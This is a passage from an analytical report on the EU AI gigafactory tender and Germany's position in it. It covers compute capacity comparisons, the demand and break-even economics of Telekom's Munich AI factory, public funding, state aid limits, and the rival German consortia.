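This rate falls as chips improve, and the next table shows how much difference that makes. Its last two rows are assumptions about future chips, not measurements. They use sites that companies have announced in South Korea and Abu Dhabi, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at these sites partly from the planned power supply.

| Basis | Power per H100-equivalent | One site with 100,000 | Seven sites with 600,000 | What 2 GW would hold |
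|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 1.4 kW | 140 MW | 840 MW | 1.4 million |
| KIRA's low scenario for 2028 | 0.94 kW | 94 MW | 560 MW | 2.1 million |
| South Korean site, 2028 | 0.59 kW | 59 MW | 350 MW | 3.4 million |
| Abu Dhabi site, 2030 | 0.25 kW | 25 MW | 150 MW | 8.1 million |

If a gigafactory only just meets the computing minimum, its share of Germany's AI capacity target could fall to about 1% by 2030. If its owners use the full 150 MW power connection that the tender requires, its share would stay at 7.5%.

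Next to the largest American sites, the minimum looks small.

| Site | Status in September 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich | Running | 24,000 |
| One large gigafactory | Minimum for phase 2 | 100,000 |
| Colossus, Memphis | Running | 275,000 |
| All seven gigafactories | Minimum for phase 2 | 600,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene (Texas) | Planned | 1.0 million |
| Fluidstack campus, France | Planned for 2028 | 1.3 million |
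| Colossus 2, Memphis | Planned for 2026 | 2.2 million |

The two Colossus sites belong to Elon Musk's company xAI, and Stargate is the data centre programme of OpenAI and its partners. The seven gigafactories together would have little more than a quarter of the capacity that xAI planned for Colossus 2, and would be about three years later. They would have less than half the capacity that one private project in France is supposed to have, and 0.3% of the 220 million H100-equivalents that KIRA expects worldwide in 2028.

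Some of the figures for planned sites come from unofficial reports, and companies do not build everything they announce. But the comparison still favours the gigafactories in one respect, because EuroHPC's formula counts newer chips as more H100-equivalents than Epoch AI's 16-bit measure does. A site with about 31,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips has 100,000 H100-equivalents under the tender rules, but only 71,000 by KIRA's method.

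A gigafactory comes closer to the largest American data centres when measured by power. In March 2026 Bitkom noted that the ten largest American data centres together have as much capacity as all those in Germany. The ten average about 300 MW each, twice the minimum for a large gigafactory.

### Enough to use AI widely

The German government wants the country to remain among the world's most important data centre locations and wants capacity to grow as fast as demand (Bundesregierung). It does not claim that Germany will match the United States, and arguably Germany does not need to.

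Part of the gap between Germany and the United States comes from the size of their economies. Germany has 610 kilowatts of data centre capacity for every billion euros of economic output, while the United States has 1,700 and China 2,100, according to Bitkom. The United States has almost 18 times Germany's capacity because its economy is about six times as large and it has nearly three times as much capacity relative to output. Germany would have needed 7.6 GW to match the American ratio in 2024. Meeting the overall target would bring Germany to about 1,330 kilowatts per billion euros if its economy did not grow, more than three quarters of the American level in 2024.

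Even that may be the wrong measure, since data centres often serve customers in other countries. Ireland has 2,310 kilowatts per billion euros, more than the United States, because large technology companies have settled there, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing Irish firms use. It makes more sense to ask how much capacity Germany needs for its own use of AI, but estimates differ widely.

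| Estimate for 2030 | Demand for AI capacity | Share that 2 GW would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Borderstep's 0.5 GW for 2025, tripled | 1.5 GW | All of it |
| Deloitte's forecast, 1.6 GW tripled | 4.8 GW | 42% |
| KIRA's 4.2 GW for 2028, with two more years of 27% growth | 6.8 GW | About 30% |

The first row is based on the doubtful assumption that German users had all the AI capacity they wanted in 2025. The other two rows compare a broad count of demand with a narrow count of supply, which makes coverage look worse than it is. The true share probably lies between the first row's figure and the other two. To know whether its target is enough, a government would first have to measure how much of its existing capacity runs AI.

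KIRA's middle level, its threshold for using AI throughout the economy and administration, is 3.4 million H100-equivalents, or 3.4 GW, at the end of 2028. The government's target of 2 GW for 2030 is well below this in power but might match it in computing capacity. At the South Korean site's number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt, 2 GW would hold 3.4 million. Germany would then reach KIRA's middle level about two years late, although demand would have kept growing in the meantime. At KIRA's own conversion rate, 2 GW would hold only 2.1 million.

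The case for a more modest aim is thus reasonable for companies and authorities that want to run AI models, but not for developing the most capable ones. Frischholz reports that the experts Bitkom surveyed for its 2026 study do not expect frontier models from Germany, and that 68% expect it mainly to train smaller models. By KIRA's estimates, a single frontier training run at the end of 2028 would use about as much computing capacity as all of Germany's AI data centres would have in 2030 if the government met its target.

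## Whether a gigafactory can find enough paying users

Public orders would cover only part of a gigafactory's costs, so its owners would have to rent out most of the site to other customers. The best evidence that Germany has such customers comes from a much smaller site in Munich owned by Deutsche Telekom, the country's largest telecoms company.

### Telekom's site in Munich

Telekom opened its Industrial AI Cloud in February 2026 in the Tucherpark, a business district in Munich. Telekom, Nvidia and the cloud provider Polarise had spent six months fitting out an existing data centre with nearly 10,000 Nvidia chips, according to Converge Digest's *Deutsche Telekom launches sovereign AI factory with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs*. Some are B200s, which suit the training of large models, and others are weaker RTX PRO graphics cards. The investment came to around €1 billion, according to *We are building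 Europe's most modern AI factory* (Abolhassan, 2025), by Ferri Abolhassan, who runs T-Systems, Telekom's division for business customers.

Telekom has given several figures for how full the site is:

| 2026 | Telekom's figure |
|---|---|
| February | More than a third of capacity in use |
| May | Blackwell chips sold out |
| September | More than 60% of capacity in use |
| November | First stage sold out |

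The May figure comes from TelcoTitans' *DT mulls Munich AI Factory expansion as customers soak up capacity* and the September figure from *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026), an item on an investor news site. Both figures could be correct, although they seem to contradict each other. A site can be sold out and still partly idle if customers have signed for chips they do not use yet.

Demand also differs between the two kinds of chip. *Ausverkauft* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that Abolhassan said in November that customers mainly wanted the Blackwell chips, and that the other class was harder to sell and needed more explanation. Nvidia's Blackwell generation includes both kinds, but Abolhassan presumably meant the B200s. These may have sold out by May while many of the graphics cards were still available. An operator that buys the wrong chips can therefore have a waiting list for one kind while the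 other is unused.

The customers include Siemens, Daimler Truck, the chemical park operator Currenta, two robotics companies (Agile Robots and Wandelbots), PhysicsX, which makes AI for engineering, and Noxtua, which makes AI for lawyers. They use the site to develop robots and simulate production processes, among other things. Abolhassan said that Daimler Truck can now test new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven. Developers are also using the site to train Soofi, which Telekom presents as a sovereign European language model, according to *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich* (Kühn, 2026). Telekom also wants to serve public authorities, and All About Industries reports that it is working with the software company SAP on a joint platform for them.

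On 9 November Telekom announced that it would spend almost €250 million on a new floor, raising the site's capacity from 12 MW to 20 MW (Le Maistre, 2026, *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*). Telekom says it will double the number of high-performance chips by adding Nvidia's newer B300, but has not said how many it is buying or when they will arrive. At 1.9 kilowatts per chip, the figure assumed earlier for the similar GB300, the extra 8 MW could run only about 4,200 chips, so the doubling probably refers to the B200s and not to all 10,000 chips.

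Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, praised the project as an investment without state money, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München*. The expansion is stronger evidence of demand than any forecast, because Telekom is risking its own money and knows what its customers pay and how long they have signed for. But it has published neither its prices nor the length of its contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the first €1 billion will earn a profit.

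### Free computing time and national forecasts

The AI factories should be a second source of evidence, but EuroHPC JU's June presentation does not give the number of firms that use them or the hours they use. Even a fully used AI factory would be a poor guide to a gigafactory's income, because a start-up that queues for free computing time may not rent any at the market price.

Forecasts for Germany are more encouraging. By its broad count, Deloitte expects demand for AI capacity there to reach 4.8 GW in 2030. A 150 MW gigafactory would need only about 3% of that, so low total demand is unlikely to stop a German one from filling up.

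But these forecasts cover all the computing that German users will need, whoever supplies it. Much of it will go to cloud providers where companies already keep their data and software. Switching providers takes money and staff time, and a smaller firm may not know how to use a rented chip. Abolhassan said that medium-sized companies need advice because they cannot simply take any AI model and build an industrial application with it. Telekom therefore offers 40 ready-made models and help with using them. A gigafactory would need a similar but larger sales and support organisation.

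### Höttges's objections to the tender

At the press conference on the Munich expansion, Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said that the EU tender had disappointed him. According to Bernhard, he made three points about utilisation, the share of a site's computing capacity that is in paid use:

- The original plan was for 30 to 35% utilisation from public purchases, but this referred only to the computing part.
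- In effect, these purchases would fill at most 10 to 15% of a site.
- Operators would have to keep 60% of capacity available for public users, which would leave expensive machines idle.

Telekom's investors could not currently finance a gigafactory on these terms, he said. He did not see land or electricity as the limiting factors.

The first range matches a figure in EuroHPC's documents, but that figure is a share of costs. In draft slides presented in 2025, EuroHPC JU offered grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment and mentioned guaranteed purchases of computing time as an alternative. Under the final rules, the EU contributes up to 17%, and matching funds from the member states bring the maximum to 34%. The form of public support has therefore changed since 2025, but the level has hardly changed.

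How much of a site's capacity the EU and the member states can buy with 34% of the equipment cost depends on the price of computing time. Suppose a site has 200,000 H100-equivalents and costs €5 billion, of which €4 billion is for computing equipment. The EU and the member states could then spend €1.36 billion over five years, or €272 million a year. This buys 16% of the site's capacity at €1 per H100-equivalent per hour, and 10% at €1.50. Höttges's estimate of 10 to 15% is therefore realistic for a site of this size. At the same prices, the same money would buy twice the share of a site with the minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

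The 60% is harder to explain. EuroHPC JU's description of the two lots does not require operators to keep 60% of a site for public users. It does give a 60% figure for Lot 2, but this applies to the computing time that public buyers purchase, 60% of which is for direct access to chips and for development environments.

Höttges may also have been thinking of very large jobs. A public buyer that owns 15% of a site's annual hours could use them all in three months by taking 60% of the chips at once, for example to train a large model. The operator would have to move other customers out of the way, and might leave chips idle beforehand to make room. However, the tender requires the operator to provide such a block only as far as possible and by mutual agreement, so these jobs would be an inconvenience but would not require the permanent reservation that Höttges described.

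EuroHPC does not seem to have replied to him publicly. Its tender documents limit the public role to that of an anchor customer in a mainly commercial project. This suggests EuroHPC might answer that a public share of 10 to 15% is not a defect in the tender, because the operator is responsible for finding the other customers.

Höttges had an interest in describing the terms as poor, because Telekom was considering a gigafactory and would benefit from better terms. The company had not decided whether to invest, although he said he would prefer to build in Bavaria. He said that Germany urgently needs one or more gigafactories, but that Telekom wants one only if it can make money with it. Whoever builds one also has to make sure there is enough demand, he said, according to osna.fm's *Telekom Doubles AI Server Power in Munich*.

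### What a €5 billion site would have to earn

The following example shows how much a gigafactory would have to sell. All the figures are assumptions:

- The site costs €5 billion, and the owners write this off evenly over five years, which means that they count a fifth of it as a cost each year.
- It draws 100 MW around the clock and pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- Public buyers spend €2 billion over the same five years.
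- It has 200,000 H100-equivalents, or about 44,000 GB300 chips.
- All customers pay €1 per H100-equivalent and hour, which is about €4.55 for an hour on a GB300.

| Per year | |
|---|---|
| Write-off | €1,000 million |
| Electricity (876,000 MWh) | €88 million |
| **Total cost** | **€1,088 million** |
| Public purchases | €400 million |
| **Needed from other customers** | **€688 million** |

The site can sell 1.75 billion chip-hours a year. Public buyers take 23% of them, and other customers have to rent another 39% for the owners to break even. If each of these other customers rents 200 chips, Hess and Sieker's figure for a typical smaller customer, the site needs about 86 such customers at all times.

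This case is favourable because it leaves out interest, staff, repairs and profit, and assumes more public money than the tender would allow for such a site. If €4 billion of the €5 billion went into computing equipment, public purchases under the 17% limit would come to €272 million a year, and other customers would have to pay €816 million.

#### Utilisation

Nearly all of a gigafactory's costs are fixed, so almost all the revenue from hours rented beyond the break-even point is profit, while any shortfall in rented hours below that point turns almost entirely into losses.

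| Utilisation | Income per year | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | €1.40 billion | €0.31 billion profit |
| 62% | €1.09 billion | None |
| 40% | €0.70 billion | €0.39 billion loss |
| 23% (public buyers only) | €0.40 billion | €0.69 billion loss |

The owners need the gigafactory to be 62% full on average over the five years. Telekom's Munich site started just over a third full and took about seven months to pass 60%. If the gigafactory were only a third full in its first year, it would have to average 69% over the other four.

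#### Chip lifetime and falling prices

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The third column shows how much of the site all customers together have to rent.

| | Needed from other customers per year | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €0.69 billion | 62% |
| Site lasts six years | €0.52 billion | 53% |
| Site lasts four years | €0.94 billion | 76% |
| Investors also expect a return of 8% a year | €0.94 billion | 76% |
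| Prices fall by 10% a year | €0.69 billion | 76% |
| Prices fall by 20% a year | €0.69 billion | 92% |
| Prices fall by 30% a year | €0.69 billion | Impossible, even if full |

Falling prices are the greatest danger here and are hard to avoid. By EuroHPC's count, Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip does 60% more work than the GB300. If both chips cost the same to buy and run, a competitor that opened later with the Vera Rubin could charge 37% less for the same work and earn as much per chip. The owner of the older chips would then have to lower prices to keep customers. A chip's useful life therefore often ends well before it breaks, because it no longer earns enough.

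Several of these changes would probably happen at the same time. With an expected return of 8% and prices falling by 10% a year, the site would have to be 92% full for all five years. Investors could reasonably decline to fund it even if they believed demand for AI would be strong.

Electricity matters much less. It makes up 8% of the annual cost in the starting case, and halving its price would lower the break-even point by only about 2.5 percentage points. So the German associations' argument that competitiveness depends on the electricity price is weaker for a gigafactory than for an ordinary data centre, whose computers cost less per megawatt than AI chips.

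### From 20 MW to 150 MW

After its expansion, the Munich site will have 20 MW. A gigafactory needs 120 or 150 MW for computing in its second phase, which is 6 or 7.5 times as much. Four things make it risky to infer from the Munich site that a gigafactory would fill up.

The first customers are usually the most eager. Siemens and Daimler Truck have engineers who know how to use thousands of chips, and both companies have a good reason to keep their design data in Germany. Later customers may need more persuasion, lower prices or more help. Siemens is also a partner in the Munich project, so its use of the site may be weaker evidence of demand in the wider market.

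A few large projects can also fill a small site. A company training a model on 2,000 chips uses a fifth of a 10,000-chip site, but less than a twentieth of a 44,000-chip site. When the training project ends, the operator needs a new customer for all 2,000 chips at once.

Telekom also limited its risk by selling the first stage before ordering the second, which cost a quarter as much. If demand had stopped in September, Telekom would not have had to spend the €250 million. A gigafactory has to finance a far larger building and power connection before most customers arrive.

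Up to seven gigafactories would also open at about the same time, and they would compete for European customers with each other and with hyperscalers and neoclouds. By contrast, Telekom's facility had few German rivals of a similar size when it opened.

Abolhassan said Telekom's list of interested customers was so long that he could easily equip six to seven more floors. If each floor has 8 MW, like the one Telekom is adding now, they would bring the site to between 68 and 76 MW, about half of the 150 MW for a large gigafactory. Public orders would add to that, so the estimate is quite encouraging if it is accurate. But it comes from a sales chief and counts interested customers rather than signed orders. Abolhassan also said that companies could get money, land and even electricity, but that everyone who offered these eventually asked whether the site would fill up and pay for itself.

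The tender's two phases reduce the risk somewhat. In phase 1, EuroHPC expects a large gigafactory to use only 20 to 50 MW for computing, 1 to 2.5 times as much as the expanded Munich site. Telekom's experience is a fair guide to demand at that scale. It is a much weaker guide to phase 2, for which a company with Telekom's present customers would have to almost double its sales every year until 2029. Demand for AI might well grow that fast, but the owners would have to commit before they knew whether it would.

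### What signed contracts would show

EuroHPC accepts letters of intent, memoranda of understanding and advance contracts as proof of demand, but some are much stronger evidence than others. In a letter of intent, a company usually states that it would like to rent capacity, but it can change its mind without paying anything. A memorandum sets out the planned cooperation in more detail but is often no more binding. Under an advance contract, the customer owes money once the site is ready.

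A take-or-pay contract, in which the customer pays for the agreed hours whether it uses them or not, is the safest kind of contract for a lender. In the starting case above, take-or-pay contracts worth €688 million a year would cover all the costs that public purchases do not. Letters of intent for the same amount would not guarantee any of that revenue.

Even a binding contract can leave much of the risk with the operator, depending on its terms:

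| Term | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Length | Does it last as long as the owners need to pay off the chips? |
| Price | Is it fixed, or does it fall with market prices? |
| Cancellation | What does the customer pay if it leaves early? |
| Customer | Could it still pay if its own business went badly? |
| Concentration | How much income would the site lose if its largest customer left? |

A two-year contract would secure the income from a chip while it is new and rents for a high price, but not in the following three years, when it is hardest to rent out. A start-up may sign for five years and go bankrupt after two. A hyperscaler is much more likely to pay, and one contract with it could fill most of a site. But such a contract would be little evidence of demand from European companies, which the programme is supposed to serve.

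The tender somewhat limits who can be a customer. According to EuroHPC JU's June presentation, users may come only from like-minded countries, broadly the same ones whose companies may join a bid. The operator has to screen all users, including those who rent computing time through a hyperscaler. The public supervisory body must also approve access agreements with foreign companies that could affect the EU's security or strategic interests.

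The public orders might take some customers away from the operator. EuroHPC expects operators to offer public buyers very competitive prices. If a government resold some of its computing time, it might sell to companies that would otherwise have rented from the operator directly. The operator would still receive the public money, but its other sales would fall.

The bids are confidential, so the public will not see the customer contracts behind them. The clearest public evidence that a gigafactory has enough paying users would be loans from banks that have seen the contracts and would lose money if the site went unused. Announcements of interest from well-known companies would be much weaker evidence.

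## Where German and EU efforts help each other and where they compete

A gigafactory in Germany needs public money from Germany as well as the EU. In July 2026 the federal government told parliament that it would guarantee to buy computing time if a private consortium won with a German bid. It named no sum and said it could not yet give details.

In a paper for the Bundestag's budget committee, the government had already offered €805 million towards a gigafactory, according to *Pläne für eine europäische KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland* (Lemke, Bremer and colleagues, 2026), a list of 39 questions from Die Linke. The money would come from the special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, which Germany finances with debt outside its regular budget.

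### What €805 million would pay for

The €805 million is 17% of about €4.7 billion, a plausible equipment cost for one gigafactory, so the government may have worked it out from the EU's 17% limit. The figure is older than the tender, in which EuroHPC set amounts for each size of site. Germany has to at least match them:

| Sites in Germany | German share, phase 1 | German share, both phases (maximum) | How far €805 million would go |
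|---|---|---|---|
| One medium-sized | €100 million | €500 million | Covers everything |
| One large | €200 million | €1 billion | Covers phase 1 and about 80% of the total |
| One of each | €300 million | €1.5 billion | Covers phase 1 and about 54% of the total |
| Two large | €400 million | €2 billion | Covers phase 1 and about 40% of the total |

The money would therefore cover the first phase of two sites, but not the expansion of both. It could cover one large site, because the EU's purchases would also stop at €805 million if the equipment cost €4.7 billion.

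Germany does not have to pay until the site is ready to operate, which is unlikely before 2028. Until then, the government mainly needs parliament's permission to commit money from later budgets. This may explain why the government left out the gigafactory in July, when Die Linke asked what money was available for private data centres in 2026 and 2027. It listed budget lines only for a separate European project on distributed computing. The 2027 budget was still a government draft at the time, and parliament could change it.

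The EU's timetable has already clashed with German budget procedure once. In 2025 Germany committed up to €19.7 million to the AI factories in Stuttgart and Jülich, about a fortieth of the sum for the gigafactory. According to a Bundestag budget document, the government did so without first informing the budget committee because EuroHPC had already chosen the sites and set 1 April as the starting date. Other countries have similar trouble, so EuroHPC gave bidders for medium-sized sites more time.

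If EuroHPC chooses no site in Germany, the promise lapses. The government has not said what it would do with the €805 million in that case.

### What the strategy can do for a German bid

In principle, the German strategy complements the EU tender. EuroHPC's experts will assess each bidder's land, approvals and grid connection, and the strategy is meant to improve all three.

The strategy will come too late to make much difference to the bids. EuroHPC moved the deadline for large sites again at the end of November, from 3 to 30 December, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* of 3 December. Bids for medium-sized sites are due on 4 February 2027. The government's first progress report on the priority areas and the check of permit procedures is due in March 2027, after both deadlines. A German bidder therefore needs a site where the work to secure land, permits and power is already well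 advanced. The strategy's measures could help more in the second phase, when a large gigafactory has to expand to 150 MW.

In return, a gigafactory would help the government keep one of its 28 promises and give public authorities a large contract with a European provider, which is another of the strategy's aims. The planned change to the trade tax would matter less, because a company set up only for the gigafactory would pay all its trade tax to the host municipality anyway.

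eco complained in *Hurdles for the AI Gigafactory* (June 2025) that it was not clear which federal ministry was responsible for AI and data centres. Nine months later, Lemke and colleagues were still asking how the research and digital ministries divided the work on the gigafactory. The digital ministry wrote the government's reply of July 2026, which suggests that it now leads, at least in dealings with parliament.

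### Eighteen countries and at most seven sites

Eighteen countries are taking part in the joint procurement, but there will be no more than seven gigafactories, so at least eleven countries will not get a site of their own unless cross-border projects win. Every government wants the EU's money spent at home, which makes competition for sites the most direct conflict between Germany's plans and those of its neighbours.

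Governments cannot easily outbid each other with purchases, because anything they add beyond the EU's share must comply with state aid law. They therefore compete mainly on the sites and the companies behind them.

The known rival bids are organised differently. In Spain, the construction group ACS plans to bid for one of the large sites with the telecoms company Telefónica and the bank Santander, according to a report by Unternehmen-Heute of 20 October, which relies on the newspaper Handelsblatt. In Portugal, the state is organising the bid, while the Nordic-Baltic bid involves several countries.

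ACS is also the parent company of Hochtief, a German construction group that has been preparing its own bid for a large site. The two companies could therefore compete for the same three places, and the tender requires them to draw up their bids completely independently.

French and German sites would compete for investors and customers whatever EuroHPC decides about the gigafactories. Fox and colleagues count France among the countries that would expand more ambitiously than Germany, even if Germany got a gigafactory with 100,000 chips.

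Vienna, another early rival, applied in 2025, as did Bavaria, and both quickly formed consortia with local companies, heise online's *Bavaria and Vienna apply as locations for EU-funded AI gigafactories* reported. But no consortium can win with a site in Vienna unless Austria joins the procurement, which it had not done by the end of July 2026.

Expensive electricity is only a small handicap for Germany in this contest. In the example of the €5 billion site, power made up 8% of the annual cost. A rival that paid half as much for electricity could lower its price by about 4%. This would gain it one point out of 100, because price counts for a quarter of the final score. A bidder that is late with its grid connection could lose far more points, or miss the 18-month limit for opening the site.

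#### Could Germany win more than one?

The rules allow Germany to win more than one gigafactory, and EuroHPC's scoring has no bonus for countries without a site. The limit is the €805 million that Germany has promised, which would pay for a second German site in the first phase only.

The AI factories are a rough precedent for the gigafactories. Germany already had two when it won none in the third round, according to Table.Media's *New AI factories* (2025). EuroHPC is thus willing to give a country two sites, but most host countries have only one. With only seven gigafactories, the governments on EuroHPC's board may be less generous, although they are supposed to follow the experts' ranking. Germany can realistically hope for one site, but a second would be surprising.

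### How the German alliance broke up

Germany's largest technology companies originally wanted to bid together. In 2025, Telekom, SAP, Siemens, the cloud provider Ionos and Schwarz Digits, the IT division of the retail group that owns Lidl and Kaufland, planned a joint expression of interest. The plan failed, partly because SAP and Siemens were very hesitant, according to BÖRSE ONLINE.

Six proposals for German sites then reached the Commission in the informal call. Press reports cited by Lemke and colleagues named Telekom, the Schwarz Group, Ionos, the Bavarian government and the Saxon chip industry association Silicon Saxony among those behind them. In August 2025, *KI Gigafactories*, a position paper by the German AI association KI Bundesverband, supported initiatives from North Rhine-Westphalia and an effort forming in Baden-Württemberg around the Heilbronn AI campus IPAI and the research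 network Cyber Valley.

Telekom and the Schwarz Group later discussed a joint gigafactory, but by the time the tender opened they were planning separate bids. Ionos had teamed up with Hochtief. In October Hochtief was also negotiating with Vodafone and looking at several sites. On 3 December Handelsblatt, citing three insiders, reported that Vodafone and Ionos had pulled out. None of the three companies would comment, and it is unclear whether Hochtief will continue with other partners.

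This leaves at least six groups that have planned or considered a bid:

| Group | Home or preferred region | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Telekom | Höttges would prefer Bavaria | Undecided in November |
| Schwarz Digits | Baden-Württemberg | Planned its own bid in July |
| Hochtief | Several sites under consideration in October | Reportedly lost two partners in December |
| Blue Swan | Bavaria | Planned its own bid in July |
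| Impossible Cloud | Hamburg | Planned its own bid in July |
| Polarise | North Rhine-Westphalia | Planned in August to join a consortium |

A company might build outside its home region. Schwarz, for example, is based in Baden-Württemberg but is planning a large private data centre on the Baltic coast.

Bavaria has the most visible role of any state. Its government supports Blue Swan, according to a document from the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament. In it, a member of parliament cites media reports that the state was backing Ionos, and asks whether such separate efforts make sense against American and Chinese companies. Telekom might become another Bavarian contender. Its decision depends on whether the project is financially viable, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. If Telekom and Blue Swan both proposed sites in Bavaria, they would compete for the same federal money.

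Separate bids have some advantages. The companies have to offer EuroHPC lower prices or better sites, and Germany does not depend on one consortium holding together. If Telekom decides against bidding, others can still enter. An alliance of five companies with different interests might also have argued for months about who would pay for the chips.

But each group has to find its own land, power supply, lenders and customers for what will probably be a single German site. Several may approach the same manufacturers. Since a letter of intent commits a company to little, a carmaker could sign one for each of three bidders and later rent from only one. Together, the German bids could then make demand look three times as large as it is. It is impossible to tell whether this is happening while the bids are confidential.

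A joint bid would also have made it easier to share the risk. Hochtief can build a data centre but needs a partner to run it and sell computing time, so losing a cloud provider and a telecoms company at the same time is serious. Telekom has customers but finds the terms too risky for its investors. Schwarz has a large retail business whose IT needs could fill part of a site. These strengths would complement each other, but the failed talks suggest that the companies did not see enough benefit in combining them.

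### State aid and the limits of German influence

The federal government cannot simply choose the best of these companies or tell them to merge, because EuroHPC, for state aid reasons, keeps national governments out of the selection.

EuroHPC JU explained in guidance before the tender that a government may not limit its promise to projects in a single country, because that would give it some control over which kinds of consortium it finances. If EuroHPC selects a German site, the federal government must pay its share wherever in the country the site is. A state such as Bavaria may contribute some of the money, but the federal government must guarantee the whole sum.

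The German strategy calls for a German data centre operator to lead the consortium, but the tender requires only that the lead company be European. A French or Spanish company could propose a site in Brandenburg, win, and be entitled to German money. By EuroHPC's reasoning, Germany would risk a state aid problem if it made a German lead company a condition of its funding promise. The government can probably express a preference for a German company, but it cannot require one.

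Contact with bidders is sensitive for a similar reason. EuroHPC told governments that they could hold consultations open to all but should not discuss the content of future bids with particular consortia. On 14 January 2026 the digital ministry invited federal and state state secretaries, along with industry representatives, to a six-hour workshop on the gigafactory. According to a Handelsblatt report cited by Lemke and colleagues, one aim was an internal commitment to direct public demand for computing to a German gigafactory. The ministry had asked the states beforehand how many AI chips they needed.

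This does not prove that the government favoured a bidder. A promise to use whichever German site wins favours German sites over foreign ones, but not one German company over another. Extra purchases outside the tender could raise new questions, because public buyers normally have to follow procurement rules and a purchase above the market price could count as aid to the operator. Cheap land or a loan guarantee from a state that wants the site could also count as aid. A consortium that needs such help to make its finances work should have it checked before lenders rely on it.

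### Distributed computing as a third route

Germany is also taking part in an "important project of common European interest" (IPCEI) that spreads computing over many smaller sites. An exception in state aid law lets several governments subsidise companies for this kind of joint project if it has wider benefits for Europe and the Commission approves the aid.

The German name translates as "distributed computing continuum". Companies are supposed to install computers close to users and connect sites so they can share work. A factory could, for instance, control its machines from a small data centre nearby and send less urgent tasks to a larger one. A gigafactory is a poor substitute for the small data centre because the data may have to travel hundreds of kilometres.

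Germany has at most €5 million for this in 2026, and the government's draft for 2027 contains €80 million. The money is listed under "digital infrastructure for distributed data processing and AI" in the same special fund as the €805 million planned for the gigafactory project. The 2027 amount is about half of the €161 million a year that the gigafactory money would average over five years.

| | Gigafactory | IPCEI |
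|---|---|---|
| Form of support | Purchase of computing time | Subsidy to companies |
| When companies get the money | Once the site is running | During the project |
| Who chooses them | EuroHPC | National governments first, then the Commission reviews the aid |
| What it adds | One very large site, or several linked ones | Smaller sites and the connections between them |

At the cost assumed earlier for a gigafactory, €80 million would pay for only about 700 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and their share of the building. Much of the money may go into networks and software instead, so the project will contribute little to Germany's megawatt targets.

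It has one practical advantage, since Germany does not have to beat 17 other countries to take part and several German companies can receive money at once. A company that loses the gigafactory tender might apply for this funding instead, if its plans fit.

The German and EU routes could help each other if sites across Europe can easily exchange computing work, because a gigafactory could then sell spare computing time to more customers. They could also compete for companies that only want to run finished AI models, since either kind of site can do this. Both possibilities are speculative for now. In July the call for companies had not yet opened, and companies cannot rely on the aid until the Commission approves it, so spending the full €80 million in 2027 looks ambitious.

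### Competition for money, chips and customers

The German and EU programmes use many of the same resources, but that alone does not show that one hinders the other. The table separates what the sources establish from conjecture.

| Shared resource | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | The same German fund is to pay for the gigafactory and the IPCEI | One would get less because of the other |
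| Investors | Telekom and Schwarz finance private data centres and have considered gigafactories | A gigafactory would delay or replace a private project |
| Chips | Both need the same kinds of AI chips | German projects would drive up prices or delay each other's orders |
| Grid connections | Connections are scarce in established regions | A gigafactory would take one from a private operator |
| Customers | The federal government wanted to steer public demand to a German gigafactory | Other providers would lose much business |

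The concern about public money is weak, because €805 million is only 0.16% of the €500 billion special fund. The EU's budget is much tighter, since its €4 billion for the second phase still depends on negotiations among the member states. Germany is the largest contributor to that budget and has an interest in limiting it. If it argues for a smaller EU budget, that could conflict with its hope for a full-sized gigafactory.

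German projects are also unlikely to compete much with each other for chips. The minimum for a large gigafactory, 100,000 H100-equivalents, would be less than 0.05% of the world total that KIRA expects for the end of 2028. Shortages could still delay deliveries, but far larger orders from foreign buyers would be the main cause.

Competition for investors is more serious because so few German companies can afford a site of this size. Telekom can either spend €250 million on another floor in Munich, where customers are already waiting, or join a project that costs 20 times as much and leaves it with most of the risk. It expanded in Munich while still hesitating over the tender, which suggests that private projects are so far holding back the gigafactory more than the gigafactory is holding them back.

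The best-documented competition is for public customers. The strategy promises a tender for a cloud platform on which authorities can use AI. EuroHPC wants finished models and services to make up much of its first order. A ministry that needs software to summarise documents could get it from either. If the government buys both without coordinating them, it may pay twice for similar services, and neither provider will be used as much as it expected.

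Steering public demand to a German gigafactory would solve part of this problem by giving the operator a steadier income and improving its chances with lenders. But if every host country reserved its public demand for its own site, a German university would not use a cheaper Spanish gigafactory, and Spanish authorities would not use the German one. The EU would have helped to build seven national facilities, each with a smaller market. The January workshop shows that Berlin was considering steering demand to a German site, but not that authorities have committed to it.

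### Private projects and one gigafactory compared

On 27 August the Schwarz Group announced a €5.6 billion data centre in Dummerstorf, near Rostock (Hesse, 2026, *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro*). It is to reach 240 MW by 2033, if the authorities approve it, and could later grow to 1 GW. At that pace, most of the gigawatt will not count towards Germany's 2030 target, so the target is harder to reach than it looks from the list of announced projects.

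Smaller projects can be just as useful in the short term. In July, Hochtief and the Irish engineering firm Dornan won a contract to build a 36 MW data centre in Berlin for the operator NTT (Quirke, 2026, *Hochtief and Turner team up to build German data centre*). Its capacity is within the range EuroHPC expects for the first phase of a large gigafactory.

| Project | Power | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
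| Telekom, Munich, after expansion | 20 MW | Not announced |
| Large gigafactory, phase 1 | 20–50 MW | 2028 |
| NTT, Berlin | 36 MW | – |
| Large gigafactory, phase 2 (minimum) | 150 MW | 2029 or later |
| Schwarz, Dummerstorf, first stage | 240 MW | 2033 |
| Schwarz, Dummerstorf, full size | Up to 1,000 MW | Long term |

The figures give only a rough sense of scale, because the gigafactory's power is for computing alone and the others may include cooling. German operators added 320 MW of capacity in 2026, more than twice the minimum for a full-sized gigafactory. Even if Germany wins a large site, private projects without EU support will have to provide about 95% of the growth that the overall target requires.

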